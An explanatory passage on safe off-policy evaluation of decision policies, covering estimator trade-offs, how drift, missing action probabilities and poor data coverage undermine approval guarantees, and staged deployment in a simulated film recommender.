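Importance sampling alone was safer than the doubly robust estimator but achieved less of the possible gain. With a better scoring model, the largest possible gain for Qwen3.5-4B was 3.11 percentage points. The safe rule gained 2.23 points with the doubly robust estimator and 0.38 with importance sampling.

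### When an approval lapses

All of these methods assume that the process behind the records will stay the same. If it changes, the guarantee no longer holds, and more old data only narrow the interval around an outdated value. In the shop, a policy that keeps six units in stock may deserve approval after a year of high demand and then lose money once demand falls. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason.

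Training can give a policy some protection against drift. Sawarni and colleagues prove that training with an abstention bonus of 0.05 is equivalent to maximising the worst-case value when outcomes may shift by up to 0.1. Abstaining here means choosing between the two treatments at random, so the result does not directly cover a policy that falls back on the baseline. The operator also has to guess the size of the shift in advance.

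An approval is also unreliable if the old system did not record its action probabilities. Suppose the old policy took an action half the time, but the analyst assumes it did so a quarter of the time. Each use of that action then doubles the episode's weight, and ten uses multiply it by 1,024. The estimate and its lower bound can therefore be far too high.

For one-step decisions, an analyst can estimate the missing probabilities and combine them with a model of the rewards. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates. With 10,000 records, errors of about 0.1 in each give a product of 0.01, about the size of the ordinary sampling error. But this works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded this, the treatment will appear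 better than it is.

When the records omit actions that a candidate would take, importance sampling with non-negative returns can underestimate the candidate's value, because the missing actions contribute nothing to the estimate. For example, if a candidate worth 0.6 earns a third of that from actions the baseline never took, the estimate averages only 0.4. The candidate will probably fail the test, which is safe but may mean rejecting a good policy. Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that operators with poor coverage collect more data before deploying a new policy.

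Methods that predict the rewards of missing actions can make the opposite error. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) simulated a film service with 800 existing films and 200 new ones. Policies trained on predicted ratings often fell far below the floor, which was 95% of the old policy's value. A method that also used the lower bound from capped returns almost always met the floor, but it hardly ever recommended a new film. It also used the same records to tune its caution and to compute the lower bound, so its stated error probability is not exact.

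Kiyohara and colleagues therefore propose several deployments instead of one. Deployments that perform better than the floor build up a budget that later policies can use to recommend new films. In further experiments, the service could then try new films without violating the safety requirement.
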